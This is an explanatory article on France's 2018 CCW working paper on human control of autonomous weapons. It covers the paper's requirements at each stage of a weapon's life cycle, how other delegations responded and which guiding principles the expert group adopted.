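# France's 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction in autonomous weapons

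## What is the paper, and why did France write it?

In the broadest common usage, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but have not agreed on what the name covers. In August 2018 France gave the expert group that holds these talks a working paper on LAWS whose title begins *Human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of emerging technologies*. It covers what people have to do, from the design of a weapon to its use, to retain command, responsibility and control. Human-machine interaction here means how and when people direct, supervise, limit or stop a weapon system.

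The paper is not binding, even on France. It matters mainly because France wrote it. France had brought the subject to Geneva, defined it more narrowly than many other delegations, and opposed a treaty. That position left open a practical question about the weapons armies were actually building.

### One document, two symbols

France submitted the paper as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.3, but the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.10, so anyone looking for it may need to search under both symbols. The group met in April and August that year, and the August papers at first had their own numbered series, "GGE.2". The final report adds them to the end of the April series, which had stopped at seven, so France's paper went from 3 to 10. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of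 Emerging Technologies* (2018) went from 4 to 11, and Australia's paper on weapons reviews went from 6 to 13. The Australian paper's old symbol still appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a list kept by a disarmament project that follows the talks.

The French paper is easy to confuse with two others. CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.3, which differs from the French symbol by one digit, is a Polish paper from April. The American paper, listed right after the French one, has the same title except for capitalization and a comma.

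### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In their SIPRI Yearbook 2018 chapter, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Davis and Verbruggen describe it as an umbrella treaty under which states agree specific rules in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. By the end of 2017 the convention had 125 states parties. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the blinding-laser protocol because it prohibited a weapon pre-emptively.

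In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on LAWS, and they held one each year from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 they replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The parties had planned two weeks of meetings for 2017, but only the week in November took place because several states had not paid their dues. In 2018 the group met for ten days, on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair.

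The group works and adopts its reports by consensus, so any delegation that objects firmly enough can keep a sentence out of the report or block a mandate to negotiate. Davis and Verbruggen cite exploitation of this rule as one reason many discussions under the convention have ended in deadlock.

A working paper sets out a delegation's views for a meeting and ranks well below a consensus report. Gill had invited states to send theirs in advance, according to a briefing by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. Wareham (2018) writes in *Report on Activities*, the coalition's account of the November 2017 meetings, that only states may submit such papers, although the April 2018 list also contains one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The group received fourteen working papers in 2018, and its report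 recorded only that it had considered them and noted them with appreciation. Nothing in the French paper could become a common position unless the other delegations accepted it in a separate text.

### Agenda item 6(b) and the "sunrise slide"

The topic of France's paper, human-machine interaction, came from a list of subjects that states had agreed in November 2017 to discuss the following year. Wareham calls that list the most heavily negotiated part of the meeting's report. The topic became item 6(b) of the 2018 agenda, which begins with the "human element in the use of lethal force" and continues with the phrase that France, like the United States, used as its title. Separate items covered the characterisation of the weapons, their potential military applications, and the policy options.

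Gill had good reason to give the human side its own agenda item. Earlier discussions had stalled over the definition of LAWS, and in 2017 the chair had steered the group away from that question. Gill prepared three slides for the debate on 11 and 12 April 2018. The first, which delegates came to call the "sunrise slide", is a diagram showing where people and machine interact over a weapon's life. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists four stages in the April version. Some delegations immediately asked for another stage at each end, and the August version includes both.

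| Stage | April 2018 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Political direction before development |
| 1 | Research and development | Research and development |
| 2 | Testing and evaluation, verification and validation, reviews | Testing, evaluation and certification |
| 3 | Deployment, command and control | Deployment, training, command and control |
| 4 | Use and abort | Use and abort |
| 5 | (none) | Post-use assessment |

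A solid line on the diagram marked a political limit. National rules could apply to every stage, but international or industry-wide regulation might apply to only some of them.

The slide favoured one of two competing views of human control. Some delegations wanted people to keep control over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking a target. Others looked at the weapon's whole life cycle and asked how much control people could exercise at each stage. The first view sets a fairly strict test at the moment of attack. Under the second, a government can also count its design choices, testing and training as control, so a weapon may pass with less supervision when it attacks. An obvious worry is that responsibility is diluted when so many people share it. Some delegations answered that it is not, because accountability runs through every stage.

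Gill's second slide showed how far the group was from a common vocabulary. It listed four verbs (from "maintaining" to "preserving"), six qualifiers (among them "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient") and eight nouns (including "control", "judgment" and "supervision") that delegations had used, which could be combined into 192 different phrases.

### What France had said before August 2018

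French diplomats had been in this debate from the start. In an otherwise critical letter to the French armed forces minister, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) thanked France for putting the subject on the CCW's agenda in 2013 and for chairing the first meeting in May 2014. France wanted the subject to stay at the CCW, which deals with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and brings military and legal experts together. Some supporters of a ban saw little chance of getting one by consensus and were looking at other forums, such as the Human Rights Council.

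France defined LAWS precisely and very narrowly. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs* by a participant in the meetings, sets out the definition. LAWS are mobile systems that adapt to their surroundings on land, at sea or in the air, select a target and fire lethal munitions without human intervention or validation. They have no communication or control link with the chain of command, through which orders pass and responsibility is assigned. They can learn as their environment changes, so their behaviour is to some degree unpredictable. Systems that meet this definition do not exist. Another French paper, *Characterization of a LAWS*, quoted in PAX's *Keeping Control* (2017), expressly excludes remotely operated and supervised systems.

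Much of French policy followed from this definition. Many supporters of a ban wanted to make "meaningful human control" a condition of any weapon's legality. France found the expression vague and, when applied to LAWS, contradictory, since a weapon under meaningful human control would not be fully autonomous. France also doubted that anybody would want a LAWS, because commanders need to know what is happening and to direct operations, and a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict is militarily useless. France considered a preventive ban premature because nobody can show that a weapon that does not exist would break the law, and because an autonomous system might in certain circumstances even respect IHL better than soldiers do.

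France has a sound reason for defining LAWS so narrowly. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it wants to avoid confusing them with remotely operated or supervised weapons, which always involve a human operator. But as a result, the definition covers only machines that nobody has and that, by France's own account, no sensible commander would use. It excludes weapons that have considerable autonomy but keep some link to a commander.

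Brigadier Patrick Bezombes, a French officer of the armament corps, made this very visible when he spoke on an expert panel at the November 2017 meeting. Acheson (2017), in *Losing control*, reports that he divided automated systems into four levels, each further from human command than the one before:

- teleoperated
- supervised
- semi-autonomous
- autonomous

He said many countries were already developing and deploying the first three. He advised the group to concentrate on future technologies such as fully autonomous weapons, which are not subordinate to the military hierarchy and which people can neither control nor deactivate. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to limiting the discussion to future technologies. Switzerland made the most useful distinction, arguing that a narrow definition may be necessary when states regulate but hinders earlier discussion, because existing systems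 help show how a weapon with some autonomy can comply with IHL. This argument is persuasive because, if the difficulty lies in how people supervise machines, the systems they supervise now provide evidence about it.

France's proposal for what the group should actually do came in a joint paper with Germany, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, for the same meeting. The two governments suggested a political declaration, which would not be legally binding, and a code of conduct. A committee of technical experts was also part of the plan, as France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) confirms. Kayser and Beck (2018), in *Crunch Time*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, list the principles that states would affirm in the declaration:

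- international law applies in full
- humans are accountable for the use of lethal weapon systems and responsible for their design and employment
- humans take the ultimate decision on lethal force
- humans keep "sufficient human control", which requires enough information about the weapon, about its operating environment and about how the two interact
- states develop practical national measures to carry all this out

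The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the proposal in November 2017. The United States wanted neither a political agreement nor a legal one. The campaigners criticized the plan from the other side. They thought it lacked the moral and logical coherence to be credible, and suspected its sponsors of wanting to be seen doing "something". That criticism is harsh, but the draft principles did have a weakness. They relied on the word "sufficient", one of the six qualifiers on Gill's slide, so somebody would have to work out how much control is enough, and at which stage.

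Pressure to do so also came from Paris. In March 2018 AI for Humanity, a report written for the government by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, suggested that France look into the level of human-machine interaction required in the development, deployment and use of such technology. On 16 March the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced "Man-Machine-Teaming", a research programme in which the procurement agency and the companies Dassault Aviation and Thales would develop artificial intelligence for combat aircraft. She promised that humans would remain in the decision loop throughout.

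Later that month the magazine *WIRED* asked President Emmanuel Macron whether machines could ever be trusted to kill without human intervention. "I'm dead against that", he replied. He said a machine might prepare everything and reduce the uncertainties, but "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision", because somebody has to be responsible for it. This went further than France's diplomats had gone. In November 2017 France had told the group only that it would not deploy LAWS "unless they can comply with international humanitarian law". A good enough machine could in principle meet that condition, but Macron's objection applies however good the machine is. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noticed the mismatch and told Parly in its letter of 3 April that French policy left it confused. It also asked how the planned aircraft would keep meaningful human control over identifying,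 selecting and engaging targets.

That question concerned what people must do when a weapon is partly autonomous. France's narrow definition of LAWS did not cover it, since an aircraft that works with a pilot has a link to the chain of command. Parts of a French answer were already circulating. The chair's summary of the April meeting reports that unnamed delegations called for a "double principle of command and subordination", under which people must frame a weapon's mission and make any later change to it, and a communication link must exist, even an intermittent one. Kayser and Beck attribute the same points to France. They also quote the French view that human-machine interaction "is relevant for all weapons systems", whatever their sophistication, which takes the subject well beyond LAWS as France defines them.

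Macron had said that a human must make the decision to strike, but he had not specified how far in advance that decision could be made, what the person had to know about the machine, or what the weapon could still do on its own once its communications link was down. These questions remained to be worked out for the August session.

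## What does the paper require of humans at each stage?

France mainly requires people to approve the rules and missions of autonomous weapons. Kayser and Beck quote three passages of the working paper. In the first, France wrote that a system's operating rules, the rules for its use, the rules of engagement and its missions "must always be validated by humans". In the second, it wrote that "the principle of command responsibility must remain". In the third, it wrote that the operator's ability to assess and control a system matters more than how predictable the system is in itself. A French delegate explained the position more fully on 28 August 2018, in the debate on human-machine interaction, covering first the development of weapons and then their use.

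### Command, responsibility and control

Command, in the French sense, is the authority to decide what a weapon may do and on what terms. France's 2019 reply to a European Commission consultation, *Consultation « Futurium » sur l'intelligence artificielle de la Commission européenne*, describes human command as the only legitimate authority to define and validate the rules for a weapon's operation, use and engagement. The working paper lists almost the same rules.

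Responsibility follows from command, since whoever decides must answer for the result. The French government gave two reasons for this in 2019. First, in a democracy, the final decision on lethal force belongs to an organised military command that obeys elected politicians. Second, criminal law requires a person who can be held to account, under both French law and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The treaty uses "command responsibility" in a narrower sense, in which a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed if the commander should have known of them and did nothing. This is hard to apply to machines, because a machine cannot commit a crime. France seems to use the term more broadly, to mean that the officers who send a weapon into action remain answerable for what it does.

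Control is what makes that responsibility fair. An officer who cannot influence a weapon can still take the blame for it, but only as a formality. According to the French government, a non-paper (an informal document) that France and Germany wrote for the August 2018 session broke human-machine interaction down into four elements:

- the command understands the system
- the system is subordinate to the command
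- the two can communicate
- the command controls the ultimate decisions to use lethal force

That list comes from the joint document, not from France's working paper, but it matches what the French delegate told the group that week.

### Development

France said on 28 August that before a state fields a weapon, it must show that its forces can use the weapon lawfully under international humanitarian law. States do this through the Article 36 review, the legal check on new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The designer does most of the work and must be able to evaluate how predictably the system will behave once deployed. France also mentioned the operator, and its working paper put the operator's ability first.

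Requiring people to understand how a weapon behaves is more practical than requiring the weapon itself to be predictable. For example, a sensor might confuse tractors with armoured vehicles in woodland but rarely in open desert. The weapon is not very predictable overall, but a commander who knows about the fault can avoid using it in woodland. France therefore judges the weapon together with the people who have to understand it, which makes testing and training part of control.

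France ranked the operator's ability as the most important factor, but a reviewer cannot tell from that ranking how good the assessment has to be. The assessment also stops being valid if the machine changes afterwards. To address this second problem, the French government had by 2019 recommended, "at this stage", that, for critical functions, systems not learn during a mission. They would instead record data for engineers to use in later versions, each of which would have to qualify again.

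Some delegations, which the chair's summary in the United Nations report does not name, asked more of designers. According to paragraph 15 of the summary, they wanted hardware and software that let an operator control the weapon while it is running, through specific instruments and programmed procedures. France's position depends on something similar, because a commander can only communicate with a weapon if someone has built in a way to do so.

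### Deployment and use

France did not treat deployment as a separate stage in its August statement. For the use of weapons, it relied on command responsibility and subordination. Subordination requires a human to make even those changes of mission that the system suggests. France accepted that communication links could take various forms and might be intermittent, provided that they allow sufficient control and that a human decides on the ultimate use of lethal force and answers for that decision.

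Paragraph 17 of the chair's summary covers much of the same material, but it also requires humans to make the concrete decisions on the "when and where" of the use of force. Kayser and Beck do not attribute that requirement to France. It is stricter because an officer can validate a mission lasting several hours without deciding when or where each attack will happen.

Paragraph 19 adds that a system must not become able to repurpose itself automatically and repeatedly, and that the operator must keep the capacity to intervene. The summary again names no delegation, but the ban on repurposing follows from France's position that only humans may adjust a mission. In April France had described LAWS as systems that can override the rules people gave them and write new ones without human validation. The requirement that the operator be able to intervene is harder to reconcile with what France said,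 because an operator cannot stop a system over an intermittent link while that link is down.

The summary is more specific than the French statement about what operators need to know. Under paragraph 18, they should know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that it suits the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions. Some delegations described control in use as two steps. The operator must be able to understand the situation, including when it changes or the machine malfunctions, and must then be able to override the machine, at least while it is selecting and engaging a target. France's nearest equivalent is the requirement that the command understand the system, which is different from understanding the situation the system faces at a given moment.

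These requirements still allow a machine to perform less sensitive tasks without human validation. In 2019, the French government gave the examples of sorting data for an operator and steering automatically between two points. In Geneva, France said that military artificial intelligence was meant to assist human command, not replace it.

### Does a person have to approve each attack?

France's published wording says humans must "always" validate rules and missions. One mission may include several attacks, so validating it need not mean approving each attack. The August statement also reserves the "ultimate" use of lethal force for human decision. This could mean a decision on each target, but it could equally mean the decision to send the weapon out with strict limits on what it may hit.

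The intermittent link seems to support the looser reading. France's August statement does not require a weapon that loses contact to hold its fire until contact returns, so the weapon may attack while out of contact. With that requirement, a person could approve every attack.

France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), which builds on its earlier working papers, makes the looser reading even more likely. In it, humans define and validate the rules and "a precise framework for the mission", and make "critical decisions over the use of force". But a commander may also assign tasks in identification, interception and engagement to what France now calls a partially autonomous lethal weapon system, as long as the system stays within that framework. If engagement can be delegated, the critical decisions must come earlier,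 at least in some cases. President Macron's "go or no-go decision" is compatible with this only if the "go" can cover a whole mission.

France's language also varies in strength. Command responsibility "must" remain and humans "must" validate the rules, but the operator's grasp of predictability is the "most important factor", which is advice on priorities. Kayser and Beck's account of the August statement gives the link's purpose, while paragraph 17 of the chair's summary makes the link an obligation. How strictly the link is required matters a good deal when the conditions are applied to a real weapon.

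### An artillery shell that nobody can recall

In 2018, delegations heard about such a weapon, an anti-tank artillery system described in paragraph 21 of the chair's summary. Its warhead carries two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. If the sensors detect a target, the munition fires a metal slug at it; otherwise, it self-destructs. People choose the target area, but they cannot control or abort the attack once the munitions are released. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

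The summary doesn't identify the weapon or the presenter. The weapon may be BONUS, a Franco-Swedish shell, but this is only a reasonable guess, because Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists presentations of national experience by both Sweden and the United States on 28 August. If the guess is right, France is unlikely to have meant its conditions to rule out the shell.

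| French condition | How the shell fares |
|---|---|
| Humans validate the rules for operation and use | Met before firing, through design choices, legal review and military orders |
| Humans validate the mission | Met when they choose the target area |
| The operator can assess and control predictability | Mostly met: the search area is small and the munition self-destructs if it finds nothing, but control ends at release |
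| Only humans adjust the mission | Met, since nobody adjusts it after release |
| The chain of command can communicate with the weapon | Not met after release |

Humans control this shell during development, testing and deployment, and up to the moment of release, but not afterwards. Whether it passes the French test depends on whether a communication link is obligatory. If it is, the shell fails, and so does an ordinary shell, which nobody can call back either. That would be absurd, so the sensible reading is that France wanted a link for weapons that stay in action long enough for the situation to change. But France had told the group that human-machine interaction is relevant to all weapons, whatever their sophistication, so it cannot easily exempt the shell for being simple. Requiring a link only for weapons that search beyond a set time would solve the problem, because the case for a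 link grows stronger the longer a weapon searches.

The shell also shows that supervision is only one way of controlling a weapon. Peys (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes control through human-machine interaction, where people supervise the weapon and can stop it, from control of the environment, where they use it only in places without civilians or keep people out with barriers and restricted zones. The gunners can rely only on their choice of area, so they need to be fairly sure who is in those three hectares before they fire.

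### Control at the moment of attack

The main objection to the French approach is that nobody may be in control when the weapon picks a target, even if people have set the rules, tested the weapon, trained the crew and approved the mission. This is a serious legal problem because some of the law's rules depend on facts that change. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022), which a committee adopted unanimously, treats proportionality as a judgement about values and the particular situation that only a human can make. Under the principle of precaution, it requires that users be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects if necessary.

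The usual reply, in paragraph 14 of the chair's summary, is that accountability applies at every stage. This answers the question of blame well. If a shell hits a bus, investigators can ask who chose the area, who approved the design and who trained the crew. According to paragraph 20, this may require weapons whose actions people can record, audit or explain.

This reply addresses accountability, but the objection is about control. Even if an inquiry later establishes that an officer acted wrongly, it cannot make up for the absence of human judgement when the bus drove into the search area. The group concluded cautiously that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", but only as far as is possible or feasible.

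Estonia and Finland made a better defence of early control in their working paper for the August session, arguing that human control can be meaningful even if it isn't exercised at the moment force is used. Estonia had pointed out in April that operators sometimes gain control over force by giving up part of their ability to adjust it, as with precision-guided munitions. This argument is persuasive for the artillery shell, because the time between firing and impact is short, the area is small, and the gunners' information about it is still current.

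The argument is much less persuasive if the same sensors are on a drone that searches a whole district for six hours. The officer who approved the mission in the morning knows little about the streets in the afternoon. Belgium argued in 2019 that more time and more room to move create uncertainty between activation and attack about "exactly when, where and why" the attack will take place (Kayser and Beck, 2019, *Convergence*). France's conditions would allow both weapons if a human had validated the mission and the drone had an occasional link. Distinguishing between the two would require limits on time and area.

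Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose setting such limits with "if-then" rules. Each rule would start from the weapon's mission, its surroundings and its way of working, and would then specify which of five levels of shared control the law requires for that use. Such rules could permit the shell and require closer supervision of the drone, but governments could disagree about much of their content. ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other academics, was more direct at the August session and urged states to concentrate on the critical functions instead of broad terms such as "human oversight".

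Having a person at the controls does not remove the difficulty, however, because people tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The British organisation Article 36 (2016) argued that someone who just presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not really exercise human control. The ICRC (2019) similarly concluded that people who supervise a weapon need enough time and a means to intervene, and that even then supervision is "not a panacea". Besides automation bias, it warned of poor awareness of the situation and the "moral buffer", the sense of distance that lets an operator feel that the machine is responsible.

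Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) reports that speakers at a side event to the April 2018 talks discussed two fatal errors in which people acted on machine data they had misread. Two accidents cannot show how often this happens, and misreading a display is not quite the same as trusting it too much. They do show that having a human make the decision does not always prevent deaths.

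France's scheme allows a system to suggest changes to its own mission, provided that a human makes them. An officer who accepts one sound suggestion after another has little reason to examine the next one closely, and may have only seconds to do so. Human validation would still formally take place, but it may involve little scrutiny. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces* (2025) insists that human decisions rest on context and an assessment of the situation, however useful the machine's contribution.

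Automation bias is also a problem for those who want a person to approve every attack, since approval can become a habit. The life-cycle view is useful here because designers decide whether a screen shows doubtful identifications as doubtful, and trainers decide whether operators ever practise with a system that makes mistakes. If they neglect this, the operator's later approval will be worth little.

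## How did other delegations respond?

Hardly anyone responded to the French paper by name. The main accounts of the August session record no delegation that praised or criticised it, and the United Nations report only lists it in an annex. Other papers drew more attention. UNA-UK, a British member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported in *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* that speakers referred to Britain's paper as a starting point on human control. ICRAC told the group that it agreed with Estonia and Finland about definitions.

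The delegations' silence is weak evidence that they rejected France's ideas. The American paper, which follows the French one in the series, is dated 28 August, the day of the debate, so delegations may have had little time to read either. They had also heard much of the French position in April. Their own statements and papers are a better guide to how much of that position they shared.

### The debate on 28 August

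Reaching Critical Will lists 34 speeches and presentations on human-machine interaction that day, with France's eleventh. By then few governments disputed that people must keep some control over force. Human Rights Watch (2018) had told the group on 11 April that "virtually all states" took this view. According to Acheson's *Human control for human rights* (2018), Switzerland said in August that the open question was how states should define and extend that control.

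Delegations disagreed most about which critical functions a human must control. Japan would let a machine select targets as long as a human controlled the start of an attack. Others wanted human control over both steps. Japan's position matches President Macron's "go or no-go decision" better than the French diplomats' wording does.

Some speakers objected to an idea France relied on, that people already exercise control while they develop a weapon. According to Acheson's *A simple premise* (2018), Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, had said on 27 August that legal reviews must work to ensure human control but do not constitute it. ICRAC likewise warned against mistaking weapon reviews and good design for a form of human control. This is a fair criticism of any government that stops at the design stage, but France also wanted the command to keep its authority over the weapon in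 use.

Sweden gave a presentation that week titled "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?" (Surber, 2018, *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*). Sweden therefore almost certainly presented the artillery shell that cannot be recalled once fired, which makes it more likely that the shell was the Franco-Swedish BONUS.

### How the other papers compare

Britain's paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, took the approach closest to France's. Acheson reports that Britain added "national policies" at the start of the chair's sunrise diagram and "battle damage assessment / lessons learned" at the end. The second addition has no counterpart in France's August statement. It is useful because, if a sensor confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, an army may find out only by examining what the weapon hit.

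Britain and France also defined autonomous weapons differently. The British defence ministry had described them partly as systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", although in *Shifting definitions* (2018) Article 36 welcomed signs that the ministry was becoming more flexible. The chair's summary contains a nearly identical description and adds that human oversight may still be present. By that definition, a very capable machine in constant radio contact with its commander could count as autonomous, but France would exclude it because of the link. A crude machine that has lost its link and rewrites its own rules would worry France more than Britain.

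For the United States, the key issue was instead whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders", meaning do what commanders want. Its paper preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "human control" because an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. The United States concluded that control is the wrong standard, although Article 36 had used much the same example to argue for more meaningful control. The American paper also described an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then hands it back to the pilot. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

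The American standard, "appropriate", has no fixed minimum. The United States openly permitted weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". Its example was a system confined to an enemy headquarters complex, which it compared to artillery fire on the same area. Such a weapon could in principle meet the American standard without a communication link. Whether it would meet the French standard depends, as it does for an artillery shell, on how strictly France meant its requirement for a link.

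The American rules are stricter on time limits, however. An attack on an authorised target still counts as "unintended" if circumstances have changed since the authorisation, for example because the parties have agreed a ceasefire. A weapon must therefore finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else break off or request input from an operator. France's August statement has no such limit. The American rule is the better safeguard when a drone searches a district for six hours, although the commander sets the time and could choose six hours.

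Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, objected that the American approach depends on engineering and programming being infallible. That is a little unfair, since the United States discussed past accidents in which Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft, and concluded that better training could prevent such errors. France and the United States mainly disagreed about common rules. The United States called it "impractical" to codify best practices or set new international standards, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete. France wanted states to affirm at least some principles together.

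*Categorizing lethal autonomous weapons systems*, by Estonia and Finland, holds that control can come before the moment of attack. That view would clearly allow the artillery shell, which France's link leaves in doubt. ICRAC praised the two countries for arguing that complex definitions of autonomy, such as the one in France's definition of LAWS, lead in the wrong direction. But ICRAC wanted far more control than Estonia and Finland did. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area for every attack, think actively about each one, and have the means to stop it quickly. Neither the shell nor a drone that attacks while out of contact meets those requirements.

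Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ensure "meaningful human control over critical functions" in LAWS. France had already called that phrase contradictory when applied to LAWS as France defined them. Under the broader definition that most treaty supporters used, the phrase could rule out weapons that France would accept, such as one that picks its own targets within an approved mission. The proposed mandate would also not prohibit some things that France wanted to forbid. For example, a patrol robot might change its own mission and move to another valley while a soldier approves every shot. People would still control its critical functions, so it could satisfy the three countries' text, but it would violate France's condition that only humans may adjust a mission.

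### Support for the Franco-German declaration

France and Germany jointly presented their political declaration on 29 August. Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, names Australia, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Switzerland as apparent supporters. Surber names only Switzerland besides the two sponsors. Australia probably does not belong on Acheson's list. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, counts it among five states that blocked anything beyond a mandate to discuss, together with Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and Surber also places it with the opponents of immediate legal or political restraint.

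Britain was "open to further discussing" a declaration, while Israel and Japan preferred to keep talking. The United States and Russia rejected even a non-binding text, arguing that states should comply with existing law. A larger group, including the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group, wanted a treaty. According to the United Nations report, some delegations thought a declaration could be an interim step towards a treaty.

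Acheson argued that the declaration made no sense as a compromise. In a forum that works by consensus, states that reject a treaty can also reject a declaration, so its sponsors would give up legal force and gain no support. The week's outcome supports this argument, since even Germany's milder proposal that the group focus in 2019 on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document" failed. A declaration might have done better outside the CCW, where willing governments could have adopted it without the objectors. But France wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where the United States or Russia could block its proposal.

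The sponsors' statements also differed somewhat. Germany said no outcome should imply that states assumed autonomous weapons would one day be in operation, because most delegations found weapons outside human control unacceptable. France, by contrast, had made only a conditional promise in 2017 not to deploy LAWS.

### Campaigners and Man-Machine-Teaming

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "weakly-worded" before the August session and rejected it as "inappropriate and unambitious". It counted France among five states that had explicitly refused in April to move to treaty negotiations. Amnesty International listed France among the governments "already known to be developing autonomous weapons systems" in *UN*, a news release for the same session.

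The most detailed criticism came from the campaign's French members in November. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) describes a gap between what French leaders said about killer robots and what France did in Geneva and in its research programmes. Its examples include:

- Galix, a protection system for armoured vehicles, with a fully automatic version for threats that leave the crew no time to act
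- the F21 torpedo, which detects and pursues targets by itself
- Optio, a ground robot with a 20 mm cannon that can lock onto a target but leaves the order to fire to a human
- Man-Machine-Teaming, whose developers wanted to give aircraft systems more autonomy and let them learn from situations and adapt

Tony Fortin of the Observatoire des armements, a French research group, called France's position "contradictory" in a press release from Human Rights Watch (2018). He said the ministry was developing weapons "over which human control is increasingly reduced".

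France replied that it would not let killer robots emerge, a position the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, stated several times. Her predecessor Jean-Yves Le Drian had told a senator in 2013 that French forces neither had nor planned to acquire robotic weapons able to open fire autonomously. The reply also included Macron's opposition to letting machines decide to kill.

Whether this reply is adequate depends on how LAWS are defined. None of the campaign's four examples clearly meets France's definition, so they do not prove that France was secretly building weapons it had renounced. Man-Machine-Teaming was also a research programme, and a system that learns to navigate better is different from one that learns whom to attack. But the reply does not address the campaigners' main worry, that human control would gradually shrink in weapons that never become fully autonomous. France needed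 to show how its conditions would limit actual projects involving those weapons, and the minister made only a general promise.

The campaigners made a stronger case against France's reasons for delay. France said that the weapons did not exist, that there was no agreed definition of them, and that there was no consensus for a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered the first point by citing the ban on blinding lasers. It replied to the others that negotiators normally settle definitions during negotiations and that France could support a treaty even if others did not. It also noted that France had once defended cluster munitions as militarily indispensable, then signed the 2008 convention banning them and destroyed its stocks by 2016.

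### What the group adopted

Delegates negotiated the report until after 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 September. Much of the argument was about whether to mention the benefits of autonomous weapons, as the United States, Russia and Israel wanted. Noel Sharkey of ICRAC, quoted in The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*, described Cuba as "particularly stubborn" in refusing, and said that delegates compromised by also removing the word "risks". France spoke only three times during the two days of debate on the text, compared with ten times for the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's list.

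The group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", and states added only one more in 2019 (Article 36, 2019). Principles (b) and (c) in paragraph 21 and the conclusions on human-machine interaction in paragraph 23 are closest to France's paper.

| Adopted wording | French position | Who else shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons (21b) | Command responsibility must remain | Nearly all delegations, in some form |
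| States should consider this "across the entire life cycle" (21b) | Requirements run from development to use | Britain, the United States and the chair |
| Weapons operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control" (21c) | Weapons are subordinate to the command | Unnamed delegations in April, and experts on the group's panels |
| States invest in training (23g) | Forces can use the weapon lawfully | The United States, among others |

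The phrase about the chain of command most resembles France's wording, but it may have come from elsewhere. Anthony Gillespie of University College London told the group in April that military systems, unlike civilian ones, will always be part of a command and control chain. The chair's summary of the April session already listed "subordination to the chain of command" as something an autonomous weapon might lack. France may have supplied that wording, since its definition of LAWS had for years included the lack of a link to the chain of command. If so, the influence came from France's earlier statements, which the August paper repeated.

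France's more distinctive conditions are missing from the agreed conclusions of the United Nations report, which do not require humans to validate a weapon's rules and missions, forbid the machine to adjust its mission, or require a communication link. The last two conditions appear only in the annexed summary, for which the chair alone was responsible. The ten principles and paragraph 23 also omit the term "human control", although most delegations used it. The United States had argued against it.

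Principle (a) applies IHL to "the potential development and use" of LAWS. This wording is close to the assumption that Germany had wanted to avoid, and it fits more easily with France's conditional position. France had tried to answer in its paper how much people must do at each stage, but the only conclusion in paragraph 23 on this question is that "it would be useful to continue discussions".

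## What became of its ideas after 2018?

The group's further discussions led to one new guiding principle in 2019, on human-machine interaction, the subject of France's paper. Under principle (c), this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed all eleven principles.

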